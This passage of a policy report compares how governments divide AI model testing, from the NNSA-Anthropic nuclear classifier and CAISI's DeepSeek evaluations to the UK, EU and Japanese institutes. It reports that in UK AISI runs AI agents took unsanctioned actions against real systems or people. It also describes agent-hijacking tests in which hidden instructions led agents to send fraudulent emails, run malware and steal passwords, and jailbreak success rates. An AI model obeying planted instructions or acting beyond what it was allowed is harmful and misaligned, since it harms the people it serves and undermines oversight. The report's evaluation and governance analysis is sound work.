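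After a year of these tests, the two sides started building a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic described the method when it announced the result in August 2025:

1. The NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of signs that someone was asking about weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
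2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Working from NNSA examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

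The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of weapons prompts it missed, so if p is the fraction of prompts that were about weapons, 0.052p = 0.038 and p is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that means roughly 219 weapons prompts and only 81 harmless ones.

Eighty-one harmless prompts is a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still classify all 81 correctly about 44% of the time, since 0.99⁸¹ is about 0.44. If 20 of every 100,000 real conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, that classifier would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

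Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well but gave no error rates for real traffic.

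A company could have built the software alone, but it could not have written a reliable answer key. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. Someone without access to that information cannot be sure whether a model's answer is correct, or whether an innocent-looking detail would solve a real problem for a bomb-maker. The NNSA could provide that judgement without explaining its reasons. This is probably the clearest case for giving part of the job to a technical agency with secret knowledge.

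The partnership left two gaps. Catching dangerous questions does not measure whether a model can answer them, and neither side published how much the NNSA's red team had learned from Claude. The NNSA also shaped the list, supplied the examples and checked the labels, so if its experts had missed a route to a weapon, the test would probably have missed it too. A second laboratory could look for missed routes by writing its own prompts without seeing the list.

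Political events can also interrupt this kind of work. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, Associated Press). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, pointed out that the order might affect NNSA's work with the company. Testing a product for danger is different from using it, but an official reading such an order cautiously might stop both. CAISI evidently did not read it that way, since it was still testing Anthropic's models that summer.

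### What CAISI learned about DeepSeek

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than the NNSA has about Claude. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST released on 30 September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

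The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was wider. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

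CAISI tested American models only from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results do not show that every American model is safer. MeriTalk noted that the comparison omitted xAI's Grok. It also quoted CAISI's warnings that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that naming a model was not an endorsement.

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and published the results on 1 May. It chose all the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any that produced unwelcome results. It also checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

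| Benchmark | Could developers see the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
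| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only a few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. The gaps are widest on the hidden tests and on hacking, so V4 may have benefited from seeing material like the public tests during training. But the hacking challenges were public, and all three models score close to or above 90% in mathematics and science, which leaves little room for a gap. Differences in test difficulty could therefore explain part of the pattern.

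CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

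A single ability score makes models easy to compare but is a weak measure of danger. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, only one of which was cyber, so a model could improve sharply at hacking while its overall score barely changed. The July report on GLM-5.2 was better because it estimated cyber ability separately. That estimate put the model about two months further ahead than its overall score did.

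That report also shows where CAISI would benefit from another agency's help. Its published biology test measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives, but doesn't check whether the answers are right. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. Checking accuracy would require specialists from a health agency or a weapons laboratory, and CAISI would then have good reason to keep the results secret.

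### What publication achieved

The DeepSeek reports gave businesses a comparison that did not come from a company selling a model. Trade publications reported the security findings to people who choose software, as in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). In Senator Budd's view, the reports steered businesses away from unsafe products, but his office gave no figures to support this. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the first report, and it is hard to tell whether the report slowed them.

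Publication also let outsiders catch mistakes. The 2025 report found that one American model cost 35% less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek models cost 35% more, but the correct figure is about 54%, because 1 ÷ 0.65 is about 1.54. Anyone with the original figures can correct that. A similar mistake may go unnoticed when an agency passes a result privately to a minister or a chief executive.

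Although CAISI is civilian, the announcement of its 2025 report was political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and described the exercise as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase for readers abroad. Commerce officials later argued that other countries would see testing by intelligence agencies as a weapon, but some foreign readers may already have seen CAISI's tests that way.

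### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a government technology fund and is spending over two years. The loan covers a temporary need, so $10 million is the better estimate of the funding CAISI can plan on.

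CAISI is also short of people. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Both ratios imply a similar British budget, about $90 million (six times $15 million) or $80 million (eight times $10 million), so most of the difference between them comes from whether CAISI's budget includes the loan.

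If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Those people would have to do all the work on NIST's list, which includes testing American and foreign models, looking for hidden flaws in adversaries' systems, writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

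NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Each duty may be reasonable by itself, but ten people working on biological and chemical risks would take up a quarter of our hypothetical staff of 40, and a serious laboratory study of either risk would still need outside help.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggled to hire people who could earn far more in industry, and he wanted experts to serve limited tours of duty. These tours would bring in people with current experience, but a tester might come from a developer and expect to return to one. CAISI would then need rules about who tests which company's models.

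NIST also has testers outside CAISI. Kelley reported in July 2026 (*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*) that a new programme would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The programme could spare CAISI some general measurement work, but it would not replace people who know how a cyberattack or a biological weapon works.

### Deciding what to keep secret

The arguments for publishing or classifying an evaluation differ for each of its parts, but officials often discuss secrecy as if they had to publish or classify the whole evaluation.

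Test questions are the easiest part of an evaluation to justify keeping secret, because they have to stay out of models' training data. CAISI hides the tasks in PortBench but publishes the scores, so readers lose little. Dangerous answers, working attacks, and flaws in real software that the maker has not yet fixed should also stay secret.

Deciding whether to publish scores is harder, but secrecy about them matters less after release, when criminals can try the model themselves. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and a government could similarly publish a model's scores a fixed time after release. A fixed date would also make political pressure easier to spot, since a missing report would need an explanation. No published rule of this kind existed when the White House halted CAISI's reports in June.

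Even during the halt, the GLM-5.2 report included American models' scores for comparison. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI tested versions of the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary users face. Developers' cooperation made this result possible, and CAISI published it without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

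Keeping a threshold secret stops developers from tuning a model to finish just below it, but it also keeps them from planning safeguards in advance. Under the cyber framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, which helps once the model exists. Agencies could help earlier by telling cleared staff at each company roughly where the threshold lies, just as the NNSA shared its list of warning signs with Anthropic.

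The case for publication is strongest for the reasons behind a government decision. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also worried that treating model safety as a national security matter would push consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. In a short public statement, the government can disclose that a model crossed a cyber threshold and what officials asked for in response, without describing the attack.

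### Testers with other aims

Transformer attributes the doubts about housing CAISI in the Commerce Department to the department's main purpose, which is to promote economic growth. A damaging report about a leading American model could hurt sales, so the Commerce Secretary could prefer not to see it. CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation adds to the conflict of interest, because foreign regulators might cite its findings.

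NIST's defenders can point out that trade depends on trusted measurement, because an American certificate is of little use to a buyer abroad if the seller's government would never refuse it. CAISI's second DeepSeek report also provides some evidence of independence. It found that V4 cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's finding, which had pleased the department. This evidence is limited, because a favourable finding on a Chinese model's price is much less damaging to the department than a finding that a major American model is too dangerous to release. CAISI also fixed its tests in advance, which protects against selective reporting but not against an order to report nothing.

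The NSA has a more direct conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and a model that finds software flaws is useful for that work. The agency could want to keep the model available, keep the model's best techniques secret, or leave the flaws it finds unfixed. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process lets other departments argue for fixing a flaw, but only after those departments learn about it.

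Companies worry because of what happened with a standard that NIST published in 2006. It included a method, promoted by the NSA, for generating the random numbers used in encryption. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had built a weakness into the method, and NIST advised people to stop using it. NIST had to rebuild trust in its standards because it had relied on another agency with a different purpose.

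The NSA's experience as an attacker should help it judge which tests are realistic. It has also sometimes helped defenders when it could have stayed silent. In January 2020 it publicly reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it. A sensible compromise would let the NSA build and run classified tests but require it to send every result to CISA and its own director at the same time. CISA could then press for repairs without waiting for the NSA to decide whether to tell it.

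Moving the tests to another agency would replace one conflict of interest with another. The Energy Department's laboratories want access to the best models for their own research, and health agencies may not want to alarm the public about research they fund. A second agency that checks a sample of each tester's work would address all of these conflicts, but it would cost some money and reduce secrecy.

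### Measuring a danger and acting on it

GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking challenges. Officials cannot determine from further testing whether that is too many, because the answer depends on how quickly hospitals can repair their systems, how much the same model would help defenders, whether foreign models are close behind, and how much risk the public should bear, a question on which AI engineers have no special authority.

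Technical staff can still narrow the choice. They can explain what a score means in practice, for example by estimating that a model does in an hour what takes a trained intruder a week, and say how sure they are. They can also identify which responses would reduce the danger. NIST has worked this way on face recognition for years. Companies voluntarily submit their software, NIST tests it on images the companies have not seen and publishes each named company's error rates, and police forces and border agencies decide what to buy.

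Supporters of non-regulatory testing argue that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. Aviation provides good evidence for this. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish pilots. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports.

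AI testing only partly resembles pilot reporting. A pilot's report is useful because it helps prevent the next mistake, so the regulator does not need to act against the pilot. But if CAISI finds that a model could help someone build a weapon, the government may need to act on that model. Developers also know that CAISI is only weakly separated from regulators, since the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models belongs to the same department. Companies also share a great deal with regulators when the law requires it, as drug makers do with the FDA. Non-regulatory status is therefore most useful for encouraging people to share information that would be hard to require by law, such as an engineer's candid view of where a safeguard might fail.

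A voluntary tester is also easy to ignore. The Associated Press makes this point about private evaluators, whose access AI companies can limit or end. CAISI has little more protection because, as Transformer notes, neither the rest of the government nor any AI company has a legal duty to listen to it. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately.

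Other agencies' powers can partly make up for this weakness. Callahan argued in 2024 that authority spread across government "could make it stronger", because officials could use export controls, investment rules or intellectual property law against different kinds of misuse. This works only if the officials who hold those powers are required to read the test results.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other accidents, shows that an agency can have influence without regulatory power. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The board cannot order an airline to change anything, but it can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. The Transportation Secretary must reply to each recommendation within 90 days and explain any rejection. By the board's own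 count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

An AI version would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps a few days for a model awaiting release. Elected leaders and their appointees would still make the decision, and they could overrule the testers for reasons of trade or diplomacy. But they would have to do so in a written reply, classified if necessary, which congressional committees could compare with the test result.

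## How do other governments divide the work?

The United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan each have one body that specialises in advanced AI, but their strengths differ. The British body employs skilled testers and has close ties to the intelligence agencies, but it cannot compel developers to do anything. The EU body can demand access to a model but has no intelligence service supporting it. The Japanese body answers to about ten ministries and agencies, and its work so far has mostly been writing guidance.

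| Task | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | UK AISI asks developers | The AI Office can demand it | The institute asks, or uses openly published models |
| Describing the threat | UK AISI, with cyber, defence and crime specialists | Developers first, then the AI Office and its experts | The institute and its ministries |
| Building tests | UK AISI | Developers, and contractors for the AI Office | The institute, with research bodies and foreign partners |
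| Running tests | UK AISI | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses | The institute and foreign partners |
| Judging the result | UK AISI, with no official pass mark | Developers first, then the AI Office | No one formally |
| Acting on it | The developer, or ministers | The European Commission | The developer, or individual ministries |
| Publishing or sharing | UK AISI | Developers report to the AI Office | The institute |

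### Britain's single tester

The UK government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office.

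UK AISI negotiates access, builds the tests and runs them. It has said since its early days that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. It tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix.

Other bodies supply much of the knowledge about threats. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has expertise in how intruders operate. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has chemical and biological specialists at Porton Down. The Home Office oversees policing and counter-terrorism. When the government renamed the institute, it also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence laboratory. In October 2026 it said that UK AISI, the NCSC and the digital department would plan together for incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces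 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

Many of the links between these bodies come through staff who have worked in more than one of them. The AI Security Institute says its policy and operations staff include people from the Prime Minister's office and the national security community. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the same time. Someone who has worked at GCHQ knows whom to ask there, and colleagues with the right clearances can discuss secret material without the institute building its own intelligence unit.

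Personal links can disappear when people change jobs. Beaumont no longer runs the institute, and Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and became security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government says little publicly about which staff can see classified material or who would settle a disagreement between the institute and the NCSC over a test result.

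### Money, staff and a second laboratory

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. It spends roughly $80–90 million a year, judging by comparisons with CAISI's budget. The autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

The same Budget could make British testing less concentrated. It included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. It also announced an NCSC centre for AI and cyber security in Manchester. If the new lab tests models itself, Britain will have two official evaluators for biology. They could check each other's results, but someone will need to set out in writing what each is responsible for.

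OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, more than the government is contributing. This is generous, but it lets the two companies decide how much computing the initiative's laboratory gets, even though the laboratory may have to evaluate their models.

### A foreign government can interrupt access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make developers share models, so it depends on their goodwill. For nearly three years that goodwill was enough. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

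In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still tested many of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

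Access improved within weeks. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. He did not name all the models, and he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

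Britain's internal arrangements had little to do with this episode. A single agency in charge of access gave developers one contact and probably helped the institute build its relationships, but the decision was up to the companies and another government. A British law requiring companies to submit models would strengthen the institute's position, although a developer could respond by releasing its model everywhere except Britain.

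The plans ministers announced in October contained no such law. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Ministers were only considering a duty to report serious incidents, and it might fall on the hospitals or utilities that suffer an attack instead of on the companies whose models made it possible.

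On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain currently leaves AI to existing regulators, which each apply their own laws in areas such as privacy, medicines and finance. A single regulator could have the power to enforce UK AISI's findings. It would not have to run the tests itself, but it would need a right to see the results.

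### A short route to the Prime Minister

In Transformer's view, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, although neither can regulate. Burnham's response to a letter from the institute's directors in November supported this. They wrote to him about the risk that AI systems could soon build their successors without human involvement, and warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and may not be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, quoted it to a committee of MPs the same day and announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair himself, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

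In this case a technical agency gave a warning, the head of government responded, and the public could read both. But the letter supported a policy that Burnham was already promoting, an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20. We would learn more about the institute's independence if it published a finding that embarrassed him.

The move to the Cabinet Office shortened this route, and it resembles the stronger centre that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted for emergencies affecting the whole government. The move also made the institute easier for a Prime Minister to rearrange. Ian Hogarth, its chair, warned that random reorganisations make civil servants leave, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute's main asset is its hundred or so specialists, who could earn more elsewhere, so losing even ten would matter.

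One lead agency should also be easier for legislators to question. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) knew which body to approach, but it complained on 7 September that it had asked to meet the institute in July and that the request had not been confirmed until that week. The reorganisation may explain the delay.

### The EU's regulator without an intelligence service

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates rules for AI models from rules for most of the products built on them. National authorities enforce most of the product rules, such as those for software that sorts job applications. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the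 cut-off in President Biden's 2023 order.

Developers of these models do most of the testing. They have to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It asks them to consider four kinds of danger in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

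Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The process could run as follows if officials suspected that a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for its test results and other documents.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It first consults a board of representatives from the member states.
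3. The Commission can require the developer to provide access to the model, including its source code.
4. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require safeguards, or restrict or recall the model.
5. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This gives one body a role in every task from access to enforcement, which neither UK AISI nor any American agency has. But the AI Office is mainly a regulator, so it has to get much of its knowledge of weapons and hacking from contractors and other EU bodies. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for different dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks. It can also use its own science service, the Joint Research Centre, and consult the EU's cybersecurity agency.

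A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts also advises the Office and can send it a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. This is a modest check on a single lead agency, because outsiders can point out risks that the Office has missed or would prefer to ignore.

Contractors and professors rarely know what a hostile intelligence service can do. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and no state has to share information if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests. If a model could solve a difficult problem in nuclear weapon design, French weapons scientists might recognise the danger at once, but they could not simply explain it to an office in Brussels that serves 27 countries. France set up its own AI evaluation institute in 2025. The institute draws on existing bodies, and the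 Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat has a leading role in it.

The Commission's powers were too new in late 2026 for anyone to judge how well they work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anton Leicht's sceptical view that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile and that middle-power governments should concentrate on how people use AI. It also describes a disagreement about the law's reach. A company could give European customers full documentation without changing the model, so the rest of the world might see little benefit. But the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a company may find it cheaper to use one safe version everywhere than to maintain two.

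### Japan's institute with many owners

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. About ten ministries and agencies took part, including those responsible for industry, communications, defence, policing and foreign affairs, along with national research bodies. The institute sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an arm of the industry ministry. A council of officials from the participating ministries considers the institute's general direction, and an executive director runs its work. The institute cannot order a ministry or a company to do anything, so it is closer to a coordinator than a lead agency.

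The arrangement made it easy to include everyone with a claim to the subject, and it avoided a contest over which ministry would be in charge of AI. But ten ministries are unlikely to agree quickly on anything controversial. If the institute found a dangerous skill in a new model, each ministry would have to decide what its own laws allowed. Japan's AI law of May 2025 created a headquarters under the Prime Minister, which could settle disputes among ministries, but the law set no fines for developers.

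The institute's early work included guides to AI evaluation and red teaming. In 2025, it and institutes from several other countries tested two openly available models, one from Google and one from the French company Mistral, in ten languages. The tests included requests for private information and for help with crimes, and safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Japanese speakers are well placed to test models in Japanese, which an American agency would have little reason to make a priority.

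Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in October 2025, which may give the institute better access. The institute's published work has focused on methods and safeguards and does little to establish whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon.

### Twenty jurisdictions with rules and little force

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle-powers", including the EU. They defined these as jurisdictions that host no leading developer, meaning that no company based there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026, according to outside estimates. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and separately recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Where a jurisdiction had no provision on one of these topics, they confirmed and recorded the absence.

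Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. Five had more than one provision in every area. Of all the provisions, 22% were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body was created without the power to act on its findings.

Other governments rely mostly on existing institutions. About four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcers usually have to wait until someone has caused harm. Capability evaluations are useful mainly because they happen before then.

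The study is a working paper, and it counts a minor paragraph of guidance and a major legal duty as one provision each. It also measures what governments have written down, which may differ from what they do. But its finding that there are no binding duties holds however the provisions are weighted. This suggests that governments normally separate the tester from the body with power, although the study doesn't show whether they chose to do so for good reasons or because weak bodies are easier to create.

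The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about adding testing agencies. Across ten evaluation runs, UK AISI recorded 19 occasions when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Each additional agency would need a team that can contain the models it tests.

### How much would carry over to the United States?

The middle powers have to govern models that foreign companies build. Britain is slightly unusual because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's parent company is American. The United States can use export controls, contracts and its own courts against most leading developers, and it can influence which other governments see a model. The September episode showed how large that difference is. An American lead agency would therefore secure access more easily than UK AISI does, and American officials would have less excuse for relying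 on goodwill alone.

The United States also has more agencies to coordinate. GCHQ contains both Britain's signals intelligence service and its main cyber defence agency, so UK AISI can get much of its cyber knowledge from one organisation. The American equivalents, the NSA and CISA, belong to different departments, each with its own budget, congressional committees and legal duties. A British Prime Minister can move an institute within days, while many comparable changes in the US government need congressional approval.

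Differences in funding also make the comparison harder. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget in an economy roughly an eighth the size, so Britain spends about 60 times as much on its institute relative to national income. UK AISI may find more vulnerabilities because one agency leads, because it can pay more good engineers, or because ministers protect it, and its record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Transformer doubts that simply copying the British model would work in the United States, partly because the two systems of government differ.

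The easiest British practice for the United States to adopt is staffing a civilian tester with people from the intelligence agencies, which needs no new law. The EU is a model for giving one body the right to demand access and act on the result. It has difficulty obtaining secrets because of treaties among 27 countries, but American departments all answer to one president, who can order them to share what they know with whichever agency runs the tests.

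## Which arrangements have been proposed for the United States, and how do they compare?

Since 2024, American legislators and researchers have proposed versions of all five designs: one agency that does everything, a lead with contributors, domain leads, a coordinator, and several independent testers. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ on which department should do the testing, but a bigger difference is whether anyone could stop a developer from releasing a model that tested badly.

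### One office that could refuse a release

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. Developers of the most powerful models would have needed a licence before release. The senators were less certain about who should grant it, and gave Congress three options:

- A body drawn from several agencies could coordinate oversight. It would have every kind of expertise, but somebody would have to settle disagreements about a licence.
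- An existing department, such as Commerce or Energy, could start soonest because it already has staff and laboratories. It would also bring its existing goals, such as promoting exports.
- A new agency could concentrate on AI, but it would have to recruit everyone from scratch.

That December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered advanced models as well as the chips and cloud computing that developers use to train them. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

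Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a testing programme there, including classified tests, and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. The department's weapons laboratories make it well suited to testing models for nuclear risks, and they also employ biologists and cyber specialists. But the bill would not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for could still release a model with alarming results, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules.

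Some legislators want a new agency. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency is in place to protect the public. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Commerce also promotes industry and the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so each has a conflict of interest that a new agency without those duties would avoid.

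But its independence might not last. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and will erode their neutral technical oversight. If they are right, a president could pressure a new AI agency much as the White House pressured CAISI in 2026, although creating the agency by law would at least make it harder to abolish.

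### Commerce as the lead

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed writing CAISI into law. His AI Security and Innovation Act would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill authorises $20 million a year until fiscal year 2032, twice CAISI's budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, as we assumed earlier, $20 million pays for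 80 people and $100 million for 400, before any spending on computing.

According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte thinks it unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency, and sees model evaluation as a service to the regulators of particular industries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supports establishing CAISI in law, but he told the same hearing that it should concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's real strength. A law that lists evaluation as one duty among several would let officials who agree with Kratsios spend most of the money on standards. If legislators want CAISI to lead on testing, they need to say so in the law and probably set aside money for testing.

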